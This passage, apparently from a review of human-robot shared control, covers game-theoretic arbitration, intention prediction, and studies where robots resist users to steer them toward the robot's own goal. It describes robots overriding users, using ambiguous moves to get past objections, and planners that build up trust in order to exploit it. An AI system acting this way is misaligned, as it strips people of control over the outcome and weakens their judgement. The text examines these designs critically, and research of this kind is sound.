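They also used one average human cost for everyone, arguing that w affects the outcome far more than the human's cost does, provided the estimate is reasonable. On the ruler, a fourfold error in the scale of the human's cost has the same effect as changing w from 0.5 to 0.2, so the argument holds only if people's costs lie within a narrow range. Franceschi and colleagues say the range is narrow, although *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory* lists variation between people, between tasks and over a work shift among its limitations.

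### When each side minimises its own cost

The cooperative game assumes that both players accept the weighted sum. In the *non-cooperative* game, each player minimises its own cost while taking the other's behaviour into account. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can lower its cost by changing only its own strategy.

Each player then pulls towards its own target like a spring. On the ruler, if each pulls with 2 newtons for every centimetre between the object and its target, the object stops at 5, and each side keeps pulling against the other with 10 newtons for as long as they hold it. In the cooperative game they aim for the same point, so both forces drop to zero once the object reaches it.

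The Nash solution doesn't need the person's and robot's objectives to share a common scale. Multiplying the robot's entire objective function by four, including the effort term, leaves its best response unchanged, so the object still stops at 5. The resting point depends on how heavily each side weights effort relative to the other terms in its objective. In the simulations, changing the robot's weight on effort moved the resting point in the non-cooperative game but not in the cooperative one.

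*Modeling and analysis of pHRI* also tested these controllers on a UR5, an industrial arm with a 0.85-metre reach. The third controller in the comparison treated the other side's force as an outside disturbance. A trained operator had a target of 0.6 metres, and the robot's was 0.3 metres. The operator could see both targets on a monitor and knew w, which was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. The robot was given the operator's target as well as its own.

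With the cooperative controller, both forces dropped once the arm reached the shared target. With the other two controllers, both sides kept pulling and the arm oscillated, because the operator didn't behave exactly as the model predicted. The operator's measured forces fitted the cooperative model best, but this is weaker evidence about people in general, since the operator had learned how the controllers worked and knew that the robot was cooperating.

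In the simulations, the cooperative controller gave the human a lower cost than the alternatives only when w was above about 0.6. Below that, a person who cares only about her own cost has a reason to stop cooperating and pull towards her own target. The paper therefore recommends the cooperative game when the human leads and a non-cooperative controller when the robot leads. It has no baseline in which the human or the robot works alone, so it doesn't show whether sharing the task saved the human any effort.

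Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, analyse games between these two extremes. Each player minimises

cos θ · (own cost) + sin θ · (other player's cost)

where θ is that player's degree of cooperation. If θ is 0 for both, the result is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. At 45 degrees both minimise the plain sum of the two costs, and at 90 degrees each considers only the other's. Adding the costs brings back the need for a common scale. Calderone and Oishi also prove that partial cooperation can be unstable. In some games, the equilibrium actions grow without limit as the players' degrees of cooperation approach certain values.

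### Predicting where the person is heading

In a factory, the robot would not normally have the person's target. In *Predicting human motion intention for pHRI assistive control*, Franceschi, Bertini and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict it. The network takes the last second of positions, speeds and forces, along with the robot's planned path, and predicts the person's intended path over the next 0.4 seconds. The controller uses the predicted point 0.16 seconds ahead as the person's target.

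The researchers fixed w at 0.8 because this gave enough help in trials. One operator guided a UR5 robot along three paths shown on a monitor, 20 times each, and steered around an obstacle that appeared at random. The robot had no information about the obstacle.

Training had to be repeated because the first network learned from movements made without its help, and the robot moved differently once the network began to assist. Retraining on data from assisted movements reduced the largest error from 14.3 to 3.9 millimetres at 0.16 seconds, and from 24.4 to 10.6 millimetres at 0.4 seconds. The average error was only 1 to 2 millimetres, but errors grew just before the operator turned away from the planned path, when information about the person's intention matters most.

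Franceschi and colleagues warn that a large error, even a brief one, could send the robot the wrong way. A higher w increases the effect of such an error. On the ruler, with both costs scaled 1, suppose the person's target is 0 but the robot's estimate is 4. At a w of 0.5, the shared target is 7 instead of 5, an error of 2. At 0.8, it is 5.2 instead of 2, an error of 3.2. The weight applies to the robot's estimate of the person's target, so raising it gives the person more influence only if the estimate is good. She can still push against the arm, but then she has to work against its help.

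Each round of data collection and training took nearly two hours. Adapting the finished network to a new person or object took about ten minutes, because only its last layers needed retraining. After retraining, average errors for five other people were about 2 millimetres, similar to those for the original operator. Retraining also reduced the errors when the original operator and the robot carried a 106 by 82 centimetre panel.

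People used significantly less force with this controller than with two standard ones, though Franceschi and colleagues concede that the improvement might seem minor. One of the standard controllers was *manual guidance*, in which the arm follows the person's push and adds no force of its own, so it is close to a human-only baseline. They did not test the robot alone, but without information about the obstacle, the robot would have followed its planned path and hit the obstacle.

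### Changing the weight during the task

A fixed w rarely suits a whole task. A worker may need to lead while crossing a room, but the robot is better at placing a part to the millimetre. Li, Tee and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous role adaptation for human-robot shared control*, had the robot adjust its role according to the person's force, which they treated as a sign of whether the person intended to lead or follow. Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi (2022), in *Adaptive Impedance Controller for Human-Robot Arbitration based on Cooperative Differential Game Theory*, used force in the same way to set the weight in a cooperative game.

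Their 2023 role-arbitration controller sets the weight w from the state of the task instead. The weight is normally high, but it drops when the arm comes near an obstacle, the edge of its reach, its final target, or a pose in which it loses some freedom of movement. The rules use fuzzy logic, which treats "near" as a matter of degree, so the weight changes smoothly. Above 0.5 the controller uses the cooperative game solution, and below 0.5 it switches to the Nash solution and pulls towards the robot's planned path. The person's force still changes the robot's estimate of her target, but the engineers' rules determine how much that target counts.

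Franceschi and colleagues tested this controller with five people, who moved a UR5 robot arm to a target and back in three scenarios. The team compared it with manual guidance and with *impedance control*, in which a virtual spring pulls the arm towards its planned path.

| Scenario | Manual guidance | Impedance control | Changing w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the robot has the obstacle's position | Collided | Almost always avoided it | Almost always avoided it |
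| Only the person knows about the obstacle | Avoided it, but two people overextended the arm and triggered an emergency stop | Avoided it, but slightly exceeded the arm's safe reach | Avoided it, and kept within safe reach best |
| Only the person knows about an extra stop | Reached it | Missed it | Reached it |

Impedance control required the most force in all three scenarios. The changing weight required about as much force as manual guidance when people steered around an obstacle they knew about. It required less than manual guidance at the extra stop, where the robot helped them, and more at the hidden obstacle, where the robot had to pull them away.

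As before, manual guidance approximates a human-only baseline, and there is no robot-only baseline. In the hidden-obstacle scenario, the robot would probably have done as well by itself, because its planned path already avoided the obstacle. In the other two scenarios it would have failed because it lacked the necessary information, whereas the controller had the advantage of working in all three.

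These scenarios mainly test how the controller handles missing information rather than conflicting aims. The researchers also asked participants to let the robot lead whenever they felt it taking control. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the controller would respond to someone who understood the robot's plan and still wanted something else.

### People who reason only a few steps ahead

A Nash equilibrium assumes that each player correctly anticipates the other's strategy. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) drops this assumption and uses a *level-k model*, in which people reason only a limited number of steps ahead. At the lowest level, the human acts as if the robot weren't there. The robot's next policy is the best response to that human, the next human policy is the best response to that robot,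 and so on up to five human levels.

During the task, the robot compares the system's actual movement with the movement each human policy predicts, and assigns higher probability to policies that predict better. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss one step ahead, averaged over all five policies.

There is no w, because the person and the robot have the same goal of bringing the system to rest at a known point. The robot's cost function is half the person's, but this doesn't change the best responses, just as rescaling a cost function doesn't change a Nash equilibrium. The person's goal is known and fixed, but how they reason is uncertain.

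The study used only simulated humans. On a standard test system, Ascencio Trejo and colleagues compared their rule with two others that used the same probabilities.

| How the robot chose its action | Robot's total cost | Robot's effort | Human's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost over all five policies | 112.4 | 25.8 | 67.6 |
| Stored response to the most likely policy | 187.6 | 182.0 | 64.9 |
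| Weighted average of the stored responses | 155.1 | 122.0 | 62.5 |

Under the new rule, the total that the robot tries to minimize was 40% and 28% lower than under the two other rules, entirely because the robot used less effort. This total is half the sum of the human's effort, the robot's effort and the system's distance from its goal. Doubling each total and subtracting the efforts leaves about 131 for distance under the new rule, compared with 128 and 126 under the others. The new rule kept the system no closer to its goal, and the simulated human worked slightly harder. Whether that counts as better assistance depends on the relative weights of human and robot effort, which the designers chose.

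The comparison also uses only one starting position. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues tried 50 others, but only with their own rule, which had an average cost of 91.7 with a standard deviation of 53.5. In a second simulation, with a two-jointed arm, their rule had a cost of 11.1, while the alternatives had costs of about 977,500 and 221,100. All three eventually brought the arm to its target, but the alternatives moved it so violently on the way that the gap reflects their weakness more than the new rule's strength.

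The robot's estimate of its partner's behavior was often rough. In one run with the arm, the simulated human used level 3 about 83% of the time. After a minute, the robot ranked level 3 as the most likely, but gave it a probability of only 36%. The simulated humans also drew their actions from the same five policies that the robot was choosing between, whereas a real person might follow none of them. The study didn't test the simulated human or the robot acting alone, so it can't show augmentation or complementarity, even in simulation.

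## A robot arm that knows a better goal than its user

A person clearing a table with a joystick-controlled robot arm may steer it towards a bottle that is too heavy for it to lift. Many assistance systems take the user's goal as given, as the Lunar Lander copilots did, and would help her reach for the bottle anyway. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) argue in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that a robot with information its user lacks should sometimes maximise its own reward and guide her towards a better way of doing the task. But people may lose trust in a robot that overrides them, and then stop using it.

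### Predicting whether a person will switch

*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) proposes a simple model of how people respond to such a robot. When the user and the robot pursue different goals, the user switches to the robot's goal at the next step with probability α and keeps her own with probability 1 − α. This α is called her *adaptability* and is unrelated to the α in blending rules. The model is called the *bounded-memory adaptation model* because it assumes that she works out the robot's goal from only its last few actions.

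Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues applied the model to a robot arm and two bottles in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017). The robot can't observe the user's goal or her adaptability, so it keeps a probability for every combination of the two goals and five levels of adaptability (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). It updates those probabilities each time she moves the joystick.

Suppose the user clearly wants the left bottle and the robot is clearly moving right. If all five levels of adaptability start out equally likely, the robot's average estimate of her adaptability is 0.5. When she pushes left again, the robot multiplies the probability of each level α by 1 − α, the chance that a person at that level would have resisted, and rescales the results to sum to one. Its average estimate falls to 0.25, then to 0.17 after a second refusal and about 0.12 after a third.

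A planning algorithm then chooses the movements with the highest expected total reward, taking into account what each would reveal about the user. The robot may begin by moving straight ahead, between the bottles, while it gathers evidence. It then heads for its own bottle if the user seems adaptable enough to follow, or for hers if she insists. Nikolaidis and colleagues call this *mutual adaptation*.

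### The price of disagreement

Disagreement delays the task when a person and a robot carry a table, because the table stops if they push in opposite directions. But a joystick user doesn't move the robot arm directly, so a robot rewarded only for reaching the better bottle could ignore the user without losing anything. The researchers therefore added a *disagreement penalty* to the robot's reward. The robot earns 11 for reaching its own bottle and 10 for reaching the user's, and loses 0.32 for each step on which the two goals differ.

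Leaving out discounting and uncertainty, a robot that heads for its own bottle through n steps of disagreement earns

11 − 0.32n

The robot earns 10 if it follows the user from the start. If it leads instead, it earns 10.04 after three steps of disagreement and 9.72 after four, so leading is better only if the disagreement lasts three steps or fewer. The two totals would be equal at 3.125 steps.

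If the task is long enough, a person with adaptability α resists for an average of 1/α steps. At an adaptability of 0.5, the person resists for two steps on average, a loss of 0.64, and the robot should lead. At 0.25, the average is four steps, a loss of 1.28, and the robot should follow. The threshold between leading and following is an adaptability of 0.32.

This calculation counts only future rewards and penalties, so past resistance matters only as evidence of how much more to expect. With three steps left to its own bottle, the robot will finish the movement even if the user is certain to resist every step, because 10.04 is more than 10. The user therefore can't always veto the robot's choice. Something similar happened in the simulations, where some users with an adaptability of 0 began by pushing straight ahead. By the time the robot had identified them as stubborn, it was close enough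 to its own bottle to carry on.

The balance in this rule depends on the difference between the two goals' rewards, divided by the penalty, and there is no human weight w. The designers set both rewards and the penalty. Doubling the penalty would cut the break-even point to about one and a half steps, and removing it would make the robot ignore the user. The penalty does not measure how much any particular user dislikes opposition.

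### Three robots and 51 people

Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 51 people to clear two bottles from a table with a robot arm. Each participant practised with the arm's joystick, chose which bottle the robot should take first, and then did the task three times. The researchers always made the other bottle the robot's better goal. Each participant worked with one of three robots. One always went to the better goal, one used mutual adaptation, and one estimated the user's goal and helped the user reach it.

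| Robot | Choice of bottle | Team reward | Trust and perceived collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | Always the robot's | Highest (11) | Significantly lower than with mutual adaptation |
| Mutual adaptation | 9 of 16 people ended on the robot's | Significantly different from both others | 3.94 and 3.91 out of 5 |
| Follow the user | 15 of 17 people kept their own throughout | Lowest | Not significantly different from mutual adaptation |

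When the robot used mutual adaptation, nine of the 16 participants (56%) steered to its preferred bottle in the last trial, and 12 (75%) did so at least once. Only one of those who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. Only two of the 17 people whose robot followed them changed bottles, so the robot's resistance evidently caused most of the switching.

The average rewards appear only in a plot, but the counts allow a rough estimate. If the arm reached the robot's bottle only when the participant steered it there, the average was between 10.25 and 10.69 with mutual adaptation and between 10.04 and 10.12 with the robot that followed the user.

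The fixed robot provides an agent-only baseline, because the user's input never affects the result. The robot that follows the user provides a human-preference baseline, because the human alone chooses the goal. It isn't strictly a human-only baseline, since the robot still helps with the movement. Mutual adaptation earns more of the robot's reward than the human-preference baseline and less than the agent-only baseline. It could not have shown complementarity by this measure, because the fixed robot gets the maximum of 11 every time. The order of the three robots is reversed when they are scored by the participants' initial preferences.

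The case for mutual adaptation therefore depends on trust as well as reward. Participants trusted the adaptive robot more than the fixed one (p = 0.010) and rated their collaboration with it higher (p = 0.017). Trust did not differ significantly between the adaptive robot and the one that followed the user, but with only 16 people in one group and 17 in the other, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

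The comparison with the fixed robot has different weaknesses. The researchers report telling participants in the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they report no such warning for the fixed group, whose robot disobeyed the most. Some of that group's distrust may have come from surprise. One of the five collaboration questions was also about whether the robot was responsive, which the fixed robot was designed not to be.

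### What people learn when the robot gives way

The model treats adaptability as constant during a task, but a robot's past behaviour can change how people respond to it. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a doctoral thesis with the same title as the summary paper, Nikolaidis had 43 people carry a virtual table with a robot in two rounds of two trials. The robot's preferred direction always conflicted with theirs at the start. The share of people who came to follow the robot's goal rose from 47% in the first round to 53% in the second, which was not a significant increase.

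Everyone who had switched to the robot's goal in the first round kept it in the second. Among those who had resisted, only 13% now switched, even though their trust in the robot had risen. Their confidence in their own ability had also risen, because the robot had given way and the task had succeeded.

Nikolaidis then had 58 people carry the table and afterwards pass the robot in a virtual hallway. Of those who had resisted the robot while carrying the table, 79% resisted again in the hallway. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground". Yielding to users may preserve their trust, but it also teaches them that resistance works, which makes them harder to guide next time.

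### A robot that is right by construction

In the table-clearing study, the researchers assigned the higher reward to the bottle each participant had rejected, to imitate a case in which, for example, the arm might drop one bottle while reaching for the other. Neither bottle was actually better, and the only evidence participants who switched had that the robot's bottle was better was the robot's movement towards it.

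The experiment therefore shows that many people give way to a robot that resists them, but not that they do so more readily when the robot is right. In the model, a person's adaptability doesn't depend on the quality of the robot's goal, so the same people would presumably follow the robot to the worse bottle if its rewards were wrong. If a wrong suggestion does as much harm as a correct one does good, guiding people this way helps on average only if the robot is right in more than half of the disagreements.

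The robot also learns nothing about the bottles from a user's resistance. When she insists, it lowers its estimate of her adaptability, but the rewards stay at 11 and 10. It therefore cannot distinguish a user who insists because the left bottle contains her medicine from one who insists out of habit. The disagreement penalty, which the researchers added to preserve trust, gives both users some protection because the robot usually yields in the end. This limits the damage when the robot is wrong.

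### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot whose only objective is the user's. The user knows what she wants but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. The robot infers her preferences from her orders, and at each step it either follows the order or does what it estimates she would like better. The paper defines the robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* as the expected extra reward to the user from the robot's choice over following her order literally.

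Suppose the right bottle is worth 11 to the user and the left one 10. In the paper's main model of human error, the probability that she orders an option is proportional to e^(value/β), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β set to 2, as in most of the paper's simulations, she orders the right bottle 62% of the time and the left one 38% of the time. A robot with the correct values always takes the right bottle, so it disobeys 38% of her orders and gains her an average of 0.38 per order compared with obeying them all.

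If the user stays the same but the robot's model of her swaps the two values, the robot always takes the left bottle. It then disobeys 62% of her orders and leaves her worse off by an average of 0.62 per order than if it simply obeyed.

Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of the user is correct, the best policy never does worse on average than blind obedience. The two policies are identical only if the user never makes a mistake. As a robot using the best policy learns, it eventually follows her orders only when they are best for her. A user who makes more mistakes has more to gain eventually, but the robot takes longer to learn from her because her orders are less reliable.

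The guarantee fails when the robot's model leaves out something the user cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that judged options by several features. Robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. For example, if the user wants the left bottle for the medicine in it, a robot that considers only weight and position may take her orders for mistakes. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features made the safer error of obeying more than necessary, and still did better than a blindly obedient robot.

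The paper also offers a way to detect a missing feature. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate of the user's preferences based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. With the paper's estimation method, nearly every order should pass, because almost any single order makes sense under some set of preferences. If orders often fail this check, the robot's model is probably incomplete and it should go on obeying. In simulation, the check improved results when features were missing, without reducing the long-run benefit when none were.

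Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow an order, but that for now designers should lean toward making them obedient. Their argument supports departing from an order only in order to serve the user's own preferences better. It gives much less support to a robot like the one in the table-clearing study, where the designers fixed the robot's ranking of the bottles in advance and gave it no way to learn that the ranking was wrong.

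### A threshold for stubbornness

*Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025) handles a similar conflict by giving the human's preferences an explicit weight that grows during the task. A person and a robot carry an object past obstacles and can take several routes. The robot's cost for a route is its length plus ten times its collision risk, which is higher for narrow gaps. The person's estimated cost has the same two parts, but distance and risk are distorted to match how psychological experiments suggest people perceive them.

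At first the robot leads and takes the route with the lowest

(1 − w) · (robot's cost) + w · (person's estimated cost)

The weight w is what Mahmud and colleagues call *stubbornness*. It grows according to

w = w₀ · e^(g/η)

where w₀ is its starting value and η is the person's tolerance. The quantity g measures accumulated discomfort. At each step it increases by the probability that the person would have preferred a route other than the one the team is following. When w passes 1, the person takes the lead for the rest of the task.

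Suppose w starts at 0.5 and every step is certain to go against the person's wishes. Someone with a tolerance of 5 takes over after four steps, and someone with a tolerance of 15 after 11. Equal weights can still give unequal influence, as with the cost functions for moving a shared object, because the model raises distances in the person's cost to a power below 1 to represent human perception. At a typical power of 0.75, the difference between routes of 20 and 24 metres counts as 4 in the robot's cost but only about 1.4 in the person's.

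Twenty people looked at pictures of four obstacle layouts and estimated how likely they would be to choose each route. They also watched videos of a robot leading the way and said when they would stop following it, which gave the researchers each person's tolerance. None of the participants carried anything, and all the results about team performance come from simulations that used these estimates.

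In the fourth layout, the team's cost was 2,280 when the simulated person led throughout. The robot's influence reduced it to 2,214 with a sensitive person (η = 5) and to 1,767 with a moderately or very tolerant one. These costs are based on the robot's measure of distance and risk, so the reductions are improvements by the robot's own standard. Mahmud and colleagues named a robot that always leads as the baseline in their hypothesis, but their simulations compared the method with a person who always leads. The study therefore has no agent-only baseline, although a robot leading throughout would probably have scored well on its own measure.

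The fourth layout also shows how much influence the robot can have before it hands over control. The simulated person initially preferred a different route from the robot's. The two more tolerant versions of this person took the lead at steps 42 and 66, but by then the team had moved so far along the robot's route that it had become the better one for them too, and they chose it. The example assumes more conflict than the survey found, since the real participants gave the robot's route a 41% chance on average and the alternative 36%.

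### Guiding or manipulating

A robot can change a person's choice by giving her relevant information or by making resistance tiresome. One way to tell guidance from manipulation is to ask whether the method would work just as well if the robot's goal were bad for her. If it would, her agreement is weak evidence that the robot has served her interests. The table-clearing robot does poorly on this test because it gives her no evidence about the bottles.

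The penalty also favors ambiguous movements, because it is proportional to how likely the user is to think that the robot has a different goal. Moving straight ahead, which leaves her evenly divided between the two bottles, incurs a penalty of 0.16 instead of 0.32. The researchers describe this opening move as a way to learn about the user, and it does provide information. But it also lets the robot get closer to its own bottle before she has a clear reason to object, and once it is close enough, her objections no longer change the result.

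Being open about the goal can make a robot more persuasive. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) tested spoken messages with 151 people in an online table-carrying task. When the robot resisted without speaking, 60% of participants adopted its goal. When it could also give a command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", all participants did, and their trust was equivalent to that of the silent robot's users. A robot that said "I think I know the best way of doing the task" persuaded 79%, which was not significantly more than the silent robot, and did not preserve trust as well as the one that gave commands. Some participants doubted that the statement was true, and one suggested that the robot might have been programmed to oppose them.

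A command doesn't help people judge whether the robot is right. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) tested a robot that could show people the reason instead. In a three-round task with 60 participants, the robot could deliberately try to lift a full bottle that was too heavy for it. The failure scored nothing in that round, but it showed people that they needed to empty the bottle first. A robot that planned around what people would learn from each failure scored 42% to 52% more than one that assumed they would learn everything from a single demonstration. Failing on purpose is a kind of deception if users take the failure for an accident. But the robot really couldn't lift the full bottle, and people could check that emptying it solved the problem.

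Exploiting a person's self-doubt would be much harder to defend. In the thesis experiment, people were more likely to adapt if they began with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves. Nikolaidis suggests that future experiments could lower participants' confidence, for instance by explaining less about the task or introducing "failures", and then measure their adaptability. Such experiments could help to explain why people give way to a robot. But a home robot that lowered its user's confidence would be manipulating them, even if its goal were better, because it would weaken their judgement instead of informing it.

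None of the spoken messages explained that the robot wanted to turn the table so its sensors would face the door. Nikolaidis and colleagues cite research on automated driving in which people preferred messages that explained the car's actions, such as a warning of an obstacle ahead, and drove better with them. A driver can look for the obstacle, but the people carrying the table couldn't check the robot's claim to know best. The experiment didn't test a robot that said its sensors couldn't see the door from the other side but still gave way if the person refused.

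## A robot teammate that weighs goals differently from the human

In the table-clearing study, the researchers decided in advance which bottle was the better goal. Many tasks have no single better goal because people weigh the competing goals differently. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) give the example of a rehabilitation robot that has to balance a patient's pain against long-term recovery. Patients can reasonably differ on how much pain they will accept to heal sooner. The researchers built a game around a conflict of this kind to test whether a machine adviser should adopt the person's priorities or keep its own.

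### A search with two goals

The participant plays a soldier who searches 40 buildings for gunmen. A drone scans each building and reports the probability of a threat. A program, here called the recommender, then advises whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending it takes about 15 seconds and prevents injury. Going in without it is faster, but the soldier loses 5 points of health if a gunman is inside. The participant makes the final choice, sees the outcome, and rates their trust in the recommender.

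The person and the recommender each have a reward function of the form

reward = −h · (health cost) − (1 − h) · (time cost)

where h is the *health weight*, from 0 to 1. It measures how much one goal counts against the other, whereas the human weight w measures how much one party counts against the other. The two parties can have different values of h, and the researchers treat neither as the true one.

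Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, also simulated the task, with a penalty of 10 for an injury and 10 for a delay. With these penalties, sending in the armoured robot is worthwhile if the probability of a threat is above (1 − h)/h. Someone with an h of 0.8 would send it in if the probability is above 25%, and someone with an h of 0.6 only if it is above 67%. If h is 0.5 or below, sending it in is never worthwhile.

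### What a refusal reveals

The recommender can't observe the person's health weight, h, so it infers h from her choices using *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, a method related to inverse optimal control. It assigns a probability to each possible value of h and updates those probabilities after each choice, as the table-clearing robot did for adaptability.

Trust complicates the inference, because people sometimes follow advice that they wouldn't have chosen for themselves. The model assumes that a person with trust t, between 0 and 1, simply follows the advice with probability t. Otherwise she decides for herself, and usually picks the option with the higher expected reward. If q is the probability that she would pick the recommended option herself, then

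- she accepts the advice with probability t + (1 − t) · q
- she refuses it with probability (1 − t) · (1 − q).

Suppose the threat is 60%, her trust is 0.5, and the recommender advises her to go in unprotected. For simplicity, assume h is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, all equally likely at first. The costs and the allowance for human error come from the simulation.

| Health weight h | Chance she would choose to go in unprotected | Probability of this h at first | After she refuses | After she accepts |
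|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 33% | 0.1% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 33% | 11% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 33% | 89% | 21% |
| Average estimate of h | – | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

A refusal moves the estimate much further than an acceptance, because she may have accepted only out of trust. If her trust were 0.9, accepting would lower the estimate only to 0.49, so a recommender that people already trust learns very little from their agreement.

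### Planning around trust

The recommender also predicts how its advice will affect the person's trust. Advice counts as a success if, once she knows whether there was a gunman, it turns out at least as well as the alternative by her own weights. The model keeps one running total for successes and another for failures, and average trust is the success total divided by the sum of both. If both totals are 4, and for this person a success adds 1 to its total and a failure adds 2, then a success raises her average trust from 0.50 to 0.56 and a failure lowers it to 0.40.

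The recommender then chooses the advice with the highest expected total reward, counting this building and, at a discount, all later ones. Trust affects the reward at later buildings because it determines how often the person will follow the advice there. Suppose that, by the recommender's own weights, cautious advice earns 1 point less at this building but leaves trust slightly higher, which adds 0.1 points at each later building. Ignoring the discount, cautious advice gives the higher total if more than ten buildings remain after this one. At the last building, trust has no further use, so the recommender maximizes only the immediate reward.

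A planner of this kind can learn to build up trust in order to exploit it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) found that a simulated robot manipulated trust under one model of human behaviour, and proposed adding a reward for gaining trust to correct this. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) argue that their model of behaviour avoids the problem as long as the human and robot give each goal the same weight. A person who distrusts the robot's advice then makes much the same choices as the robot would want, so the robot has little to gain from manipulating her. The argument doesn't cover a robot whose weights differ from the human's.

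### Three ways to handle the difference

The researchers compared three strategies.

- The *non-learner* assumes that the person has the same health weight as the recommender.
- The *non-adaptive learner* estimates the person's health weight and uses it to predict her trust and choices, but still plans with its own.
- The *adaptive learner* estimates the person's health weight and adopts it.

The human weight w in the advice is 0 under the two strategies that keep the recommender's own priorities. It is 1 under the adaptive strategy, to the extent that the recommender's estimate of the human's priorities is right. No strategy compromises between the two sets of priorities. The person can always refuse the advice, so these weights describe the advice and not the final decision.

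In the 2023 study, 12 engineering students each completed one 40-building mission with each strategy. They rated the adaptive learner significantly higher on a trust questionnaire than either alternative, and they followed its advice significantly more often. Their average trust in it during the mission was significantly higher only when compared with the non-learner. The paper also claims better performance in its conclusion but reports no performance score.

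The 2024 conference paper describes two larger experiments with the same design but a different *prior* for the recommender, meaning the probabilities it gives to each value of h before seeing the person choose. In one experiment, with 30 students, the recommender had an *informed prior*, which the researchers calculated from earlier players' choices. In the other, with 24 students, it had a *uniform prior*, which treats every value of h as equally likely.

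| Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed prior (30 people)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uniform prior (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
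| Advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the informed prior, none of the differences in the table was significant. With the uniform prior, adopting the person's weights significantly improved trust, agreement and workload. Team performance also rose, but not significantly.

These studies provide less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests. The *Sitemap* page of Bhat's website describes the 12-person results as initial results from a project reported in full in the conference paper. The user study in *Value Alignment and Trust* has 24 participants and the same figures as the uniform-prior experiment.

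### Why the starting estimate mattered so much

The prior gave the adaptive learner a starting point, and in the 2023 study it also set the fixed weights of the two recommenders that didn't adapt. The 2024 results make sense if it did the same there. A uniform prior has an average of 0.5, so those two recommenders would have weighted health and time equally throughout, while most players cared more about health. The informed prior already gave health more weight, because earlier players from the same student population had done so. With that prior, the two recommenders would have had roughly the right weights from the start, so adapting could have improved almost nothing.

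Average trust was higher in the non-learner with an informed prior (0.73) than in the adaptive learner that started from scratch (0.65), though this comparison is rough because the experiments used different people. For a group as uniform as these students, a good estimate of the average person worked at least as well as learning about each individual. Bhat and colleagues expect learning about each individual to matter more among people with more varied backgrounds, because one average would fit fewer of them.

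With the informed prior, participants said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (3.70 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). The researchers suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it less predictable. They had not expected this result, so it needs to be replicated.

In the simulation, trust also depended on the level of danger. When gunmen were in 30% of buildings, simulated people kept high trust even in a recommender with quite different weights, but at 70% they lost it. The drone's readings help explain this, since they cluster around 0.1 where there is no gunman and 0.9 where there is one. By the threshold above, a person with an h of 0.7 wants the armoured robot at a reading of 0.9 but not at 0.1, while a recommender with an h of 0.5 never advises it. They therefore disagree mainly at buildings with gunmen, so they disagree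 more often in the more dangerous town.

Matching weights didn't guarantee trust, however. When both parties were extremely averse to injury, trust was generally low. The recommender kept advising protection because that was best on average. But the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome, and protection looked like a waste of time whenever the building turned out to be empty. Bhat and colleagues conclude that full alignment may not always be best and suggest looking for a middle ground. They tested people at only one threat rate, 23 gunmen in 40 buildings, so the evidence for the effect of danger comes only from the simulation.

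### Whose weights the score used

If the two parties value outcomes differently, "team performance" needs a choice of weights. The researchers used the participant's. Before each mission, participants moved a slider to show how much they cared about health relative to time, and the score was

performance = h · (% of health left) + (1 − h) · (% of time left)

with h taken from the slider. A mission that ends with 70% of health and 20% of the time left scores 60 for a participant with an h of 0.8, and 30 for one with an h of 0.2. The recommender's own weights never enter the score, so it can't show what the recommender's objective lost when it adapted.

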